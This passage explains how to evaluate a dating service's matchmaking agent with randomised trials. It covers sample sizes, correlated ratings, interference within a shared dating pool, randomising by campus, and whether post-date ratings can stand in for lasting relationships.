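The last step in the list matters because an agent that is no good could still get high ratings. If its picks were so cautious that people declined most of them and went out only with the few they found irresistible, they would rate those dates highly. Counting every introduction prevents this problem when the measure is relationships at six months, because a declined match counts as one that led to nothing. It doesn't work for ratings, because nobody can rate a date that didn't happen. The volunteers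 could instead agree in advance to meet everyone the agent sends them, as people do at a speed-dating event, unless they have reason to feel unsafe.

Some volunteers will object to spending an evening with someone chosen at random. The service can honestly answer that it doesn't yet know whether its own choices are better.

### How many introductions it would take

Suppose that 3% of random introductions lead to a relationship that exists six months later, and that the company hopes its agent can raise this to 4%. The number of introductions it needs in each group is:

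n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.03 and 0.04, and the 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial therefore needs about 5,300 introductions per group, or 15,900 for all three. If the rates were 1% and 1.33%, the same proportional improvement, each group would need about 16,000.

Measuring post-date ratings takes a far smaller sample than counting relationships. Detecting a rise of 0.2 standard deviations in ratings requires about 390 rated dates per group (2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.2²). The difference in sample size shrinks if volunteers can decline introductions, because at Ditto's rate of one date for every five matches, 390 dates would take 1,950 introductions. But a company would have the ratings within weeks and would wait at least half a year for the relationships, so it might stop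 at the ratings.

Both calculations assume that the observations are independent, and on a dating service they aren't. If Ruth rates ten men, her ratings tend to run high or low together because of how readily she likes people. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between them. How readily people like others accounted for about 13% of the variation among the speed-dating students. With ten ratings each and a ρ of .13, the multiplier is 2.17, so the trial would need about 850 ratings per group instead of 390. Several women may also rate the same man, which pushes the number up again.

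### Everyone shares one dating pool

The other kind of dependence, in which helping one group can hurt the other, remains however large the sample is. If the agent introduces Ruth to Anders, he is no longer free that evening to meet Priya, who is in the random group.

A hypothetical town has 200 women and 200 men, and each person gets one introduction. Forty of the men are so easy to love that 10% of their introductions lead to a relationship, whichever woman they meet. For the other 160 men, the figure is 2%. The agent is good at identifying the 40 men but cannot predict compatibility. In the trial, the agent picks men for 100 of the women, and the other 100 women are matched at random with the remaining men.

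| Arrangement | Relationships per 100 introductions |
| --- | --- |
| Trial: women with the agent | 5.2 |
| Trial: women with random picks | 2.0 |
| Random picks for everyone | 3.6 |
| The agent for everyone | 3.6 |

The trial would show the agent more than doubling the number of relationships. But if the company then gave it to all 200 women, the total would be the same as before, because the agent only moved the 40 men from one group to the other. A sample of 200,000 would produce the same error with a narrower confidence interval.

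The remedy is to randomise whole dating pools, so that everyone in a pool gets the same kind of pick. Ditto would suit this well because, as Chang reports, it pairs students each week with others from their own university. It could base picks on the agent's choices at some universities, on popularity at others and on chance at the rest. Students would then compete only with people in their own group.

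The drawback is that each campus provides much less information than its number of students suggests. Outcomes within a campus resemble each other because some campuses have more singles, better bars or a more even balance of men and women. If the correlation between outcomes within a campus is only .002 and each campus supplies 500 introductions, the required sample roughly doubles, to 10,600 introductions from 22 campuses in each group. CoupLink tested its cap on popular women in a single region, which is far too few by this standard.

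Ditto could use fewer campuses if each one switched between methods each week in a random order, since each campus would then act as its own comparison. The weeks would still affect each other a little, because couples who get together in an agent week leave the pool. If the agent pairs off the best-liked people first, the weeks of random matching will look worse than they should.

### Whether an early rating can stand in for a late result

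Using post-date ratings would make evaluation much easier, but the company can't assume they show how relationships will turn out. The ratings have some predictive value, since speed daters who liked each other more were more likely to be in touch weeks later. But an early measure can predict a later one and still mislead a company that uses it to judge an agent.

Suppose a company matches people at random, and 40% of dates get a high rating. Of those, 6% become relationships, compared with 1% of the rest. The company then tests two agents, and each raises the share of highly rated dates to 60%.

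| Picks | Dates rated highly | Relationships after a high rating | Relationships after a low rating | Relationships overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 40% | 6% | 1% | 3.0% |
| Agent that finds suitable partners | 60% | 6% | 1% | 4.0% |
| Agent that finds charmers | 60% | 4.3% | 1% | 3.0% |

The agent that selects charming people has raised date ratings by 50% but produced no extra relationships. A company would miss this if it looked only at the correlation between ratings and relationships, because in the agent's own data a highly rated date is still four times as likely to lead to a relationship as a poorly rated one.

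Doctors have made this mistake with worse consequences. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A trial in the late 1980s compared two of those drugs with a placebo and found that more patients died on the drugs.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for whether an early measure can stand in for a late one. Among people with the same early result, the treatment they had should make no difference to the late result. For the matchmaking agent, dates with the same rating should lead to relationships equally often in every group. The charmers fail this test, with a rate of 4.3% against 6%. The test isn't foolproof, because the people who give a high rating under one method may differ from those who give it under another. For example, a hesitant man whom the agent helps to enjoy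 himself might give a high rating in the agent's group but a low one in the random group.

A stronger check is to repeat the comparison many times, in different cities or with different versions of the agent, and see whether the versions that raise ratings most also raise the number of relationships most. If they do, the company could judge the next version by ratings alone and repeat the long trial only occasionally. With 500 introductions and a 3% success rate, one campus would produce about 15 relationships, so the comparison would require a very large service or several companies willing to share their results.
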